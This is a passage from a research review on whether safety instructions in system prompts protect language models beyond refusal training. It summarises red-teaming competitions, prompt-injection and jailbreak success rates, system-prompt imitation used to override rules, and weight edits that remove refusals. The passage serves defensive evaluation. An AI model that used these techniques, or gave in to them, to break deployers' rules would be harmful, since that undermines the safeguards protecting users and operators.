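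In the organizers' published examples, the policies are in the agents' system prompts. One prompt bars a medical clerk from ever looking up anyone except the current user. Another caps the price of insulin at $35 per vial but also instructs the sales agent to maximize profit and promises it a commission. A calendar assistant's prompt says only that it deletes events when the user explicitly asks, and attackers had to get it to delete events using text hidden in an event listing. A violation in the competition therefore didn't always mean that an explicit safety rule had failed.

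Programs judged the clear-cut cases, such as a lookup of the wrong patient. When the verdict depended on meaning, three language models read the conversation and voted. Participants could appeal a rejection to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK institute. They had no reason to appeal a success they had been wrongly credited with, so appeals could correct only the violations that the judges had missed. The organizers read some of the winning submissions and found false positives. For example, one participant was supposed to make an agent write in French, which its rules forbade, and got credit for making it repeat "week-end" a hundred times.

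Attacks succeeded in 12.7% of user sessions overall. Indirect attacks, which participants hid in material such as a tool's output, succeeded in 27.1%. Direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, succeeded in 5.7%. Direct attacks are more like jailbreaks, although many of these scenarios concerned company rules that refusal training doesn't cover.

Neither figure shows how much the written policies helped, because the organizers didn't run the agents without them. The effect could be large for some rules and zero for others. Without its rule, the medical clerk would probably hand over any record on request, so even a modest success rate would mean the prompt had prevented many violations. An agent asked to send scam emails might refuse because of its training, whatever the prompt said.

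Zou, Lin and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models and found that they often transferred. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant models tended to work on many others, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. One template, with only the harmful task changed, succeeded on 58% of the tested behaviors on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Many attackers imitated a system prompt in their own text, either to add an exception to one rule or to replace all the rules. Variants of this trick worked on every model and every behavior, which is a particular concern for defenses that consist of rules in the system prompt.

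*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a later Gray Swan competition, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies again worked across several model families, but 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model. Gray Swan held further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). These rounds keep the attacks current but cover only prompt injection.

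### Claude with and without its safety instructions

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organization FAR.AI, calls on AI companies to publish safety results from before and after they add safeguards. Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for the February 2026 model Claude Opus 4.6 gives both sets of results for safeguards that consist only of text.

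The test used the tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, with 49 malicious requests, such as for help with malware, and 61 legitimate ones, some on sensitive subjects such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each request ten times without safeguards and ten times with two safeguards together: the Claude Code system prompt with extra instructions, and a reminder, attached to every file the model read, to consider whether the file was malicious. In the table, compliance is the share of malicious requests that the model did not refuse.

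| Model | Compliance with malicious requests | Success on legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.8% to 0.4% (0.02) | 91.8% to 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.2% to 2.7% (0.12) | 93.1% to 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.9% to 4.9% (0.13) | 96.6% to 98.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.6% to 3.3% (0.11) | 84.9% to 86.1% |

The survival ratios are far lower than most of those Hu and Hooi measured for an ordinary safety prompt against disguised requests, and success on legitimate requests rose slightly. The additions evidently helped the models tell malicious programming work from legitimate work. But the requests came from a fixed set, so this isn't an adaptive test. Anthropic also switched on both additions at once and describes each in only one sentence, so readers can't separate their effects or repeat the test exactly.

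How much a safety prompt can help depends on the requests. On a different set of 150 malicious coding requests, Opus 4.6 refused 99.3% without any safeguards, so a safety prompt could have added almost nothing.

The same system card includes adaptive attacks, but only for prompt injection. An automated attacker from Gray Swan targeted the models in coding environments. Against Sonnet 4.5 in its standard mode, added safeguards cut the success rate from 31.6% to 1.7% for a single attempt and from 87.5% to 25.0% for an attacker with 200 attempts. Opus 4.6 withstood all the attacks even without the added safeguards. Anthropic says these safeguards are mainly classifiers that detect injections and alert the model, so the reduction for Sonnet 4.5 isn't evidence that safety prompts work.

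It did less well on a selection of indirect attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. An attacker with 100 attempts had a 14.8% chance of success, or 21.7% when the model used extended thinking. Anthropic couldn't explain the increase, because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios and the model's answers private.

### Paid attackers against written rules

In *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini to follow the instruction hierarchy, an order of trust that puts the system prompt first, then the developer's message, the user's message and tool output. It then paid 127 people to try to make the original and the trained model break system-prompt rules, such as never revealing a PIN or never using a certain word. For each combination of system and rule type, those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510.

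| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| Trained version | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |
| Trained version with output monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% |

The last row tests the written rule plus a monitor, which is the same model checking its own answers. Judge error should matter little in the first two rows, because a short program can check whether an answer contains a PIN.

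These rates appear to be for individual attackers, unlike the 100% in the Nasr competition. There were 19 types of rule, so about 14 people must have attacked each type on each system. If each person had an independent 11.7% chance of success, there would be an 82% chance that at least one succeeded.

Most of the rules forbid harmless things, so refusal training does little to support them. Without the rule about the PIN, for example, a model would give it to nearly everyone who asked. If so, the written rules on the original GPT-5 Mini held against almost two thirds of the individual efforts to break them, at an average of 33 attempts each. This is the best evidence here that a written rule can stop inventive people, although the deployer is still exposed if anyone who succeeded shares the method.

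A model that obeys its system prompt won't necessarily resist jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models were the best at obeying the system prompt when a user contradicted it, but they did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks.

Guo and colleagues also tested written safety policies on harmful requests. They put a policy for each category of harm into the system prompt and used difficult conversations that resemble real ChatGPT traffic but don't adapt to the defense. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), describes the trained model as more responsive to such policies. Unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% in the original model to 0.7% in the trained one, but this measures the effect of the training, not the policy. The team also ran the original GPT-5 Mini with and without the policy, but published that comparison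 only as a chart.

Sandwiching made the original GPT-5 Mini more robust on a range of fixed tests but slightly reduced its capability. On the trained version, defenses of this kind helped little and reduced capability more, and some made the model less robust. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that safety prompts would work better on models that follow instructions well. OpenAI's results suggest that this may be true of stating a rule but not of repeating it, because a reminder adds less when the model already gives the system prompt priority.

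None of these tests compares how well a current model resists human jailbreak attempts with and without a safety prompt. The closest result is the comparison on GPT-5.5 by Rahman and colleagues, but it used an automated attacker, and OpenAI has since released newer models. Developers already have what they need to run a better test. OpenAI could give half of its paid attackers a model without the safety prompt, use requests the model has been trained to refuse, and publish the prompt so that others could repeat the experiment.

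## Whether trained refusals and safety prompts fail on the same attacks

A safety prompt is supposed to give a model with refusal training a second layer of protection, so that an attack that gets past one layer still has to get past the other. Suppose each layer alone would stop 90% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. If they fail on the same attacks, 10% get past both, and the safety prompt adds no protection.

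Let $R$ be the event that an attack gets past refusal training, and $S$ the event that it gets past the safety prompt. Then

$$P(R \text{ and } S) = P(R)\,P(S \mid R),$$

and the two rates multiply only if $P(S \mid R) = P(S)$. In words, an attack that beats the training must have no better chance of beating the prompt than any other attack. The survival ratio estimates $P(S \mid R)$, as long as the prompt never turns a failed attack into a successful one. $P(S)$ is the success rate against the prompt in a model without refusal training, and researchers have rarely measured it.

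The share of attacks that beat both layers can differ from the product of the two layers' failure rates even if the layers have nothing in common. Suppose half the attacks are crude and beat each layer 10% of the time, while the other half are skillful and beat each layer 90% of the time. Each layer then fails on 50% of all attacks, so multiplying the rates predicts that 25% will get past both. But even if the layers fail independently within each half, the actual figure is 41%, because the skillful attacks tend to beat both layers.

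A model's refusal does not show whether it came from the safety prompt or from refusal training, because both act through the same computation and produce a single answer. With two separate filters, an engineer could log which one blocked a request and switch either of them off. Testing the prompt alone is also difficult because it works only in a model that has learned to follow instructions, and developers usually teach instruction following and refusal together.

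### What the self-reminder figures suggest

The 2023 self-reminder study allows a rough comparison of models with more and less refusal training, because it used the same attacks on all four models. The survival ratio was 0.80 for Vicuna, which had little refusal training, and between 0.23 and 0.35 for the other three. If the reminder had worked only as well on GPT-4 as on Vicuna, GPT-4's ASR would have fallen from 20% to about 16%, but it fell to 4.65%.

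Xie and colleagues concluded that the reminder can only remind a model of values it already has. If so, the reminder makes the model more likely to use refusals it learned in training. That would help a great deal against weak attacks, where the model was already close to refusing. But an attack that suppresses the trained refusal might also defeat the reminder, because the reminder would have nothing to strengthen.

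Survival ratios are hard to compare between models whose undefended attack success rates differ so much. Attacks beat undefended Vicuna 87% of the time, many of them probably by a wide margin, so even a strong push toward refusal might not change many outcomes. An alternative is to compare odds, the share of attacks that succeed divided by the share that fail. The reminder cut Vicuna's odds from 6.5 to 2.3, which multiplied them by 0.35. The last two columns of the table apply Vicuna's survival ratio and its change in odds to the other models.

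| Model | ASR without reminder | ASR with reminder | Predicted from Vicuna's ratio | Predicted from Vicuna's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67.2% | 19.3% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% | 16.1% | 8.1% |
| Llama-2 | 14.2% | 5.0% | 11.4% | 5.5% |

The reminder reduced the odds of a successful attack on Llama-2 hardly more than on Vicuna, although Llama-2 had far more refusal training. GPT-4 and ChatGPT still did better than predicted. Vicuna's high starting rate can't explain why the reminder helped ChatGPT more. On two of the ten harmful instructions, attacks on ChatGPT succeeded 96% and 97% of the time without the reminder, more often than the average attack on Vicuna, and the reminder still brought both rates below 30%.

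ChatGPT responded to the reminder in a way that Vicuna did not, but refusal training is only one possible reason. The models also differ in size, developer and general ability to follow instructions. All the attacks came from one collection, which the researchers had filtered for success against ChatGPT. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that the prompt's effectiveness depends on refusal training.

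### How a safety prompt changes the model's internal state

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), who are not the team behind the few-shot attack with chosen examples, tested two explanations of why safety prompts work in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. A prompt might help a model recognize harmful requests, or it might make the model more likely to refuse requests it already recognizes as harmful. The team wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in matching forms, such as how to dispose of evidence and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They ran these through eight open models with 7 billion parameters each, without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts.

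They recorded the activations at the last token of the input and projected them onto the two dimensions with the most variation. Harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate groups without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably improve the separation. All three prompts moved both kinds of question in similar directions, toward the region where the models refused more often. Llama 2 refused 4% of harmless questions without a safety prompt and 21% with its official one.

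A further experiment supports the second explanation. The team developed directed representation optimization, the method that tunes a safety prompt as numerical vectors. Its objective includes a refusal term, for moving harmful requests toward refusal, and a recognition term, for telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On AdvBench, average compliance was 10.3% with the handwritten prompt and 1.4% with the optimized one. Compliance with the optimized prompt was 10.0% without the refusal term, about the same as with the handwritten prompt, and 0.5% without the recognition term.

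If safety training and the safety prompt both raise the same refusal score, an attacker needs only a stronger version of the same attack to get past the prompt. But the activations don't establish that they share a score. The team defined the refusal direction by how often the models refused, so anything that produces more refusals will tend to move activations along it. Two safeguards with separate origins could therefore still move activations in the same direction at the last layer.

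The finding about recognition suggests that trained refusals and safety prompts can also fail on the same attack when it hides the harm from the model, as the encrypted requests in Hu and Hooi's tests may have done.

The same study also contains strong evidence that a safety prompt can work without heavy refusal training. Of the eight models, only Llama 2 and Code Llama had extensive safety training. The table gives compliance with AdvBench requests for five of the others, without and with Llama 2's safety prompt, with the survival ratio in brackets.

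| Model | Plain request | Request with a GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | 27% to 4% (0.15) | 46% to 14% (0.30) |
| Orca 2 | 70% to 2% (0.03) | 82% to 8% (0.10) |
| Mistral 0.1 | 86% to 62% (0.72) | 88% to 66% (0.75) |
| Mistral 0.2 | 51% to 3% (0.06) | 62% to 3% (0.05) |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 79% to 12% with a suffix, 81% to 10% without | (0.15 and 0.12) |

Orca 2 and OpenChat gained far more from the prompt than the earlier Vicuna gained from the self-reminder, and even the newer Vicuna gained a good deal. Mistral 0.1 gained little, but the next version of Mistral was among the models that gained most, so the gain may depend on how well a model follows system-level instructions. Although these models had little refusal training, they could tell harmful questions from harmless ones and refused some of the harmful ones without the prompt, so the prompt may have strengthened something they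 had already learned.

The suffixes were a weak test of whether a safety prompt still works once trained refusals fail, because they barely weakened those refusals. The team had optimized them on Llama 2 and reused them on the other models, where they hardly did better than plain requests. Without a safety prompt, average compliance across all eight models was 49.4% for plain requests and 54.1% with a suffix.

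### Weakening one safeguard at a time

Experiments that weaken the trained refusals and then add the safety prompt provide more direct evidence. Arditi and colleagues edited the refusal direction out of the weights. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), training Llama 2 on school mathematics problems had the side effect of making it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The table compares ASR without and with Llama 2's safety prompt.

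| Model and test | Original model | After weakening refusals | Survival ratio after weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics training, plain requests | 2.75% to 0.00% | 11.00% to 1.08% | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics training, GCG | 4% to 2% | 36.7% to 15.0% | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B, edited weights, plain requests | Only tested with the prompt (0.0%) | 79.9% to 22.6% | 0.28 |
| Qwen 7B, edited weights, plain requests | Not tested with this prompt | 74.8% to 75.5% | 1.01 |

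On Llama 2, the prompt kept working after most of the trained refusals had gone. This is good evidence that what defeats the training does not always defeat the prompt. On the model trained on mathematics, the self-reminder did better than the official prompt, cutting the attack success rate from 11.00% to 0.17%.

The prompt that had protected the edited Llama 2 had no effect on the edited Qwen. Arditi's team also tried twelve system prompts, from an empty one to one that made safety the top priority. Across these prompts, ASR averaged 30.0% on the edited Llama 2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% on the edited Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Either Qwen's response to safety rules depended entirely on the direction the team removed, or Qwen never responded much to such rules. Running jailbreaks on the original Qwen with and without the prompt would distinguish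 between these explanations.

Lyu and colleagues also broke the safety prompt while leaving more of the trained refusal in place. They trained Llama 2 on the same mathematics problems with the safety prompt in front of each one. The model then complied with 18.08% of harmful requests when the prompt was present and 6.83% when it was absent. The self-reminder and in-context defense also became counterproductive when used during training. The model had presumably learned to associate these texts with answering helpfully. A deployer who adapts a model to a task should therefore leave the safety prompt out of training and add it afterwards.

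These experiments show that the two safeguards can fail separately, at least in Llama 2. But they all work by changing the weights, which the user of a commercial assistant can't do. The GCG row is the only one in which the attack is part of the input. The prompt did worse there than on plain requests, with a ratio of 0.41 instead of 0.10, and the difference remains when comparing odds. This fits a suffix weakening both safeguards, perhaps by drawing attention away from the harmful request and the rule. However, the two tests used different requests, and the team took the GCG attack from JailbreakBench, apparently without running a new search for each combination of model and prompt.

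It is also uncertain how completely such edits remove refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing the safety direction made refusals of harmful requests fall sharply, but models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in several other categories, such as incomplete or unsupported ones. Removing a direction computed from eleven kinds of refusal together broadly suppressed all of them, so they share a large common component. A deployer's rule might partly trigger the kinds of refusal that a safety edit leaves intact, which could explain why the prompt still worked on Llama 2.

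Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, reviews the later studies and calls the evidence for a single refusal direction mixed. Some studies find several directions, but steering a model along any of them has nearly the same effect. Others report that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. Later layers can also partly compensate for a component removed by an edit. "Refusal training removed" therefore describes an edited model only approximately.

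### Whether the same kinds of attack succeed

Nasr and colleagues report no measurable difference between the types of user-level attack that succeed on models with safety prompts and those that succeed on the same models without them. If attackers needed a separate trick to get past the prompt, it would probably appear in the successful attacks.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds that trained refusals and safety prompts fail on the same attacks. On three of the four models in their AgentDojo experiment, Spotlighting and sandwiching stopped almost none of the adaptive attacks, so they could hardly change which attacks got through, whether or not they share a mechanism with refusal training. Most of the comparison also concerns prompt injection, where the injected instructions often contain little that models are trained to refuse. The team presents the remark as an observation and doesn't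 give a count of attack types under each condition.

Ordinary tests with static attacks find attacks that get past the training but not the prompt, such as jailbreaks that work on ChatGPT but fail once the self-reminder is added. These tests miss attacks that get past the prompt but not the training, because the trained refusal still blocks them. Finding those attacks requires a comparison with a model that has no refusal training, which almost all of these studies lack.

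### Training models to rank the system prompt above the user

The main reply to the worry that both defenses fail on the same attacks is that developers can train models to give the system prompt priority over other text. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) compared the models of the time to a computer on which every program has full control of the machine. It proposed ranking the system prompt above the user, and the user above tool output.

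The training has to teach the model to follow lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher-ranking ones, because a model that ignored users would be useless. To produce examples, the team had a language model split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts. They placed the parts at different levels and trained the target model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top level. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. For example, if the system prompt asks for the verbs in a text and the text contains an order to print a greeting, the model should still list the verbs. When the model couldn't sensibly continue, they trained it to refuse.

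Some of the training answers came from a model with an extra warning in its system prompt to ignore any instructions in the text. The team discarded the answers in which the injection had still succeeded, then trained on the rest with the warning removed. This in effect moved the benefit of a written warning into the weights. Whether a protection comes from the prompt or from training therefore depends partly on how the developer built the model.

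Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the hierarchy examples improved its robustness on all the main tests, by up to 63%, compared with a similar model trained without them. This training worked much better than describing the order of trust in a system prompt, though doing both sometimes worked best.

Ranking could give a model a separate reason to refuse. A model might fail to identify a disguised request as harmful but still refuse it because it conflicts with the deployer's rule, or because a user has no authority to cancel that rule. An attack would then have to defeat the model's assessment of both the content and who is giving the order.

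The jailbreak results don't test this, because Wallace and colleagues put the jailbreaks in the system message. The model therefore had no higher-ranking rule to follow, and a strict ranking would have favored obeying the jailbreak. Robustness to jailbreaks still rose by over 30%, although the training data contained none. The improvement must have come from something else, possibly a greater general readiness to refuse. That would also explain why the trained model did worse than the comparison model on harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues thought the models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

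Later tests used stronger attacks and newer models. In the study by Guo and colleagues, hierarchy training cut the paid attackers' success rate by about two thirds, so ranking instructions clearly helps against people who adapt. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ran adaptive PAIR attacks on reasoning models, using tasks from the same collection, and found that robustness varied by category. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests two kinds of conflict, in which a user contradicts a rule or a tool's output contradicts the user's instructions, and reports that robustness is uneven across leading models and between the two kinds.

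According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), earlier published training methods covered only three or four levels of trust and penalized trivial and serious violations equally. The paper's own method uses five levels and gives more weight to violations of platform safety.

Refusal training doesn't cover most of the rules in these tests, so the results don't show whether a written rule still holds when an attack also suppresses a trained refusal. The ranking is also only a learned tendency, and attackers can target it directly. Participants in Gray Swan's 2025 competition did this by imitating a system prompt.

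### An experiment with four cases

To find out whether the safeguards fail together, researchers would need two versions of one model, identical except for refusal training, and would test each with and without the safety prompt. Let $a_{00}$ be the ASR with neither safeguard, $a_{10}$ with refusal training only, $a_{01}$ with the prompt only and $a_{11}$ with both. If the safeguards fail independently on attacks that would otherwise work, the prompt has the same survival ratio in both versions:

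$$\frac{a_{11}}{a_{10}} = \frac{a_{01}}{a_{00}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a_{11} = \frac{a_{10}\,a_{01}}{a_{00}}.$$

Suppose every attack works on the unprotected model, 40% work against refusal training alone, and 50% work against the safety prompt alone. If the two defenses fail independently, 20% of attacks should work against both together.

| Invented result with both safeguards | Interpretation |
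|---|---|
| 5% | The prompt works better in a model with refusal training |
| 20% | The safeguards fail independently |
| 40% | Every attack that beats the training also beats the prompt |

The answer may depend on the type of attack. The result could be 5% with a static collection of attacks, because the prompt strengthens refusals that were nearly strong enough already. It could be close to 40% if an attacker optimizes against both safeguards at once and finds one technique that suppresses both. The self-reminder figures are compatible with either outcome, so the experiment needs a new attack search for each of the four cases, with the same budget and several runs.

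New searches complicate the calculation because the four rates no longer describe the same attacks. The researchers should therefore also replay the attacks from each search on the other three cases. The most informative replay runs attacks optimized against refusal training alone on the model that has only the prompt. For comparison, the researchers would run equally long searches against the unprotected model and replay those attacks on the prompt-only model too. If the attacks optimized against refusal training succeed more often than the comparison attacks, the two safeguards share a weakness. If they don't, an attacker has to find a separate way past each safeguard.

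If the new searches almost always succeed in all four cases, the number of queries they need is the useful measure. A prompt that only adds to a shared refusal score should increase that number without requiring a different kind of attack.

The hardest part is getting a matching pair of models. Editing the weights takes little compute but may leave some refusals behind, and comparing different companies' models brings back the problems of the self-reminder study. Training two versions from the same starting point is better if both learn to follow system prompts equally well. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) used seven versions of a model with different safety ingredients in their training, and found that refusals were easiest to remove from versions that relied on them alone. Testing these versions with safety prompts and jailbreaks would come close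 to the experiment described here, though on a small model.

The cases without a safety prompt should still have a neutral system prompt of similar length. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) found that adding any system prompt lowered compliance with unsafe requests by 2% to 16%, whether the prompt mentioned safety or only asked the model to be helpful. Without the neutral prompt, some of that effect would be wrongly credited to the safety rules. All four cases also need harmless requests, so that over-refusal isn't mistaken for an independent second layer of protection.
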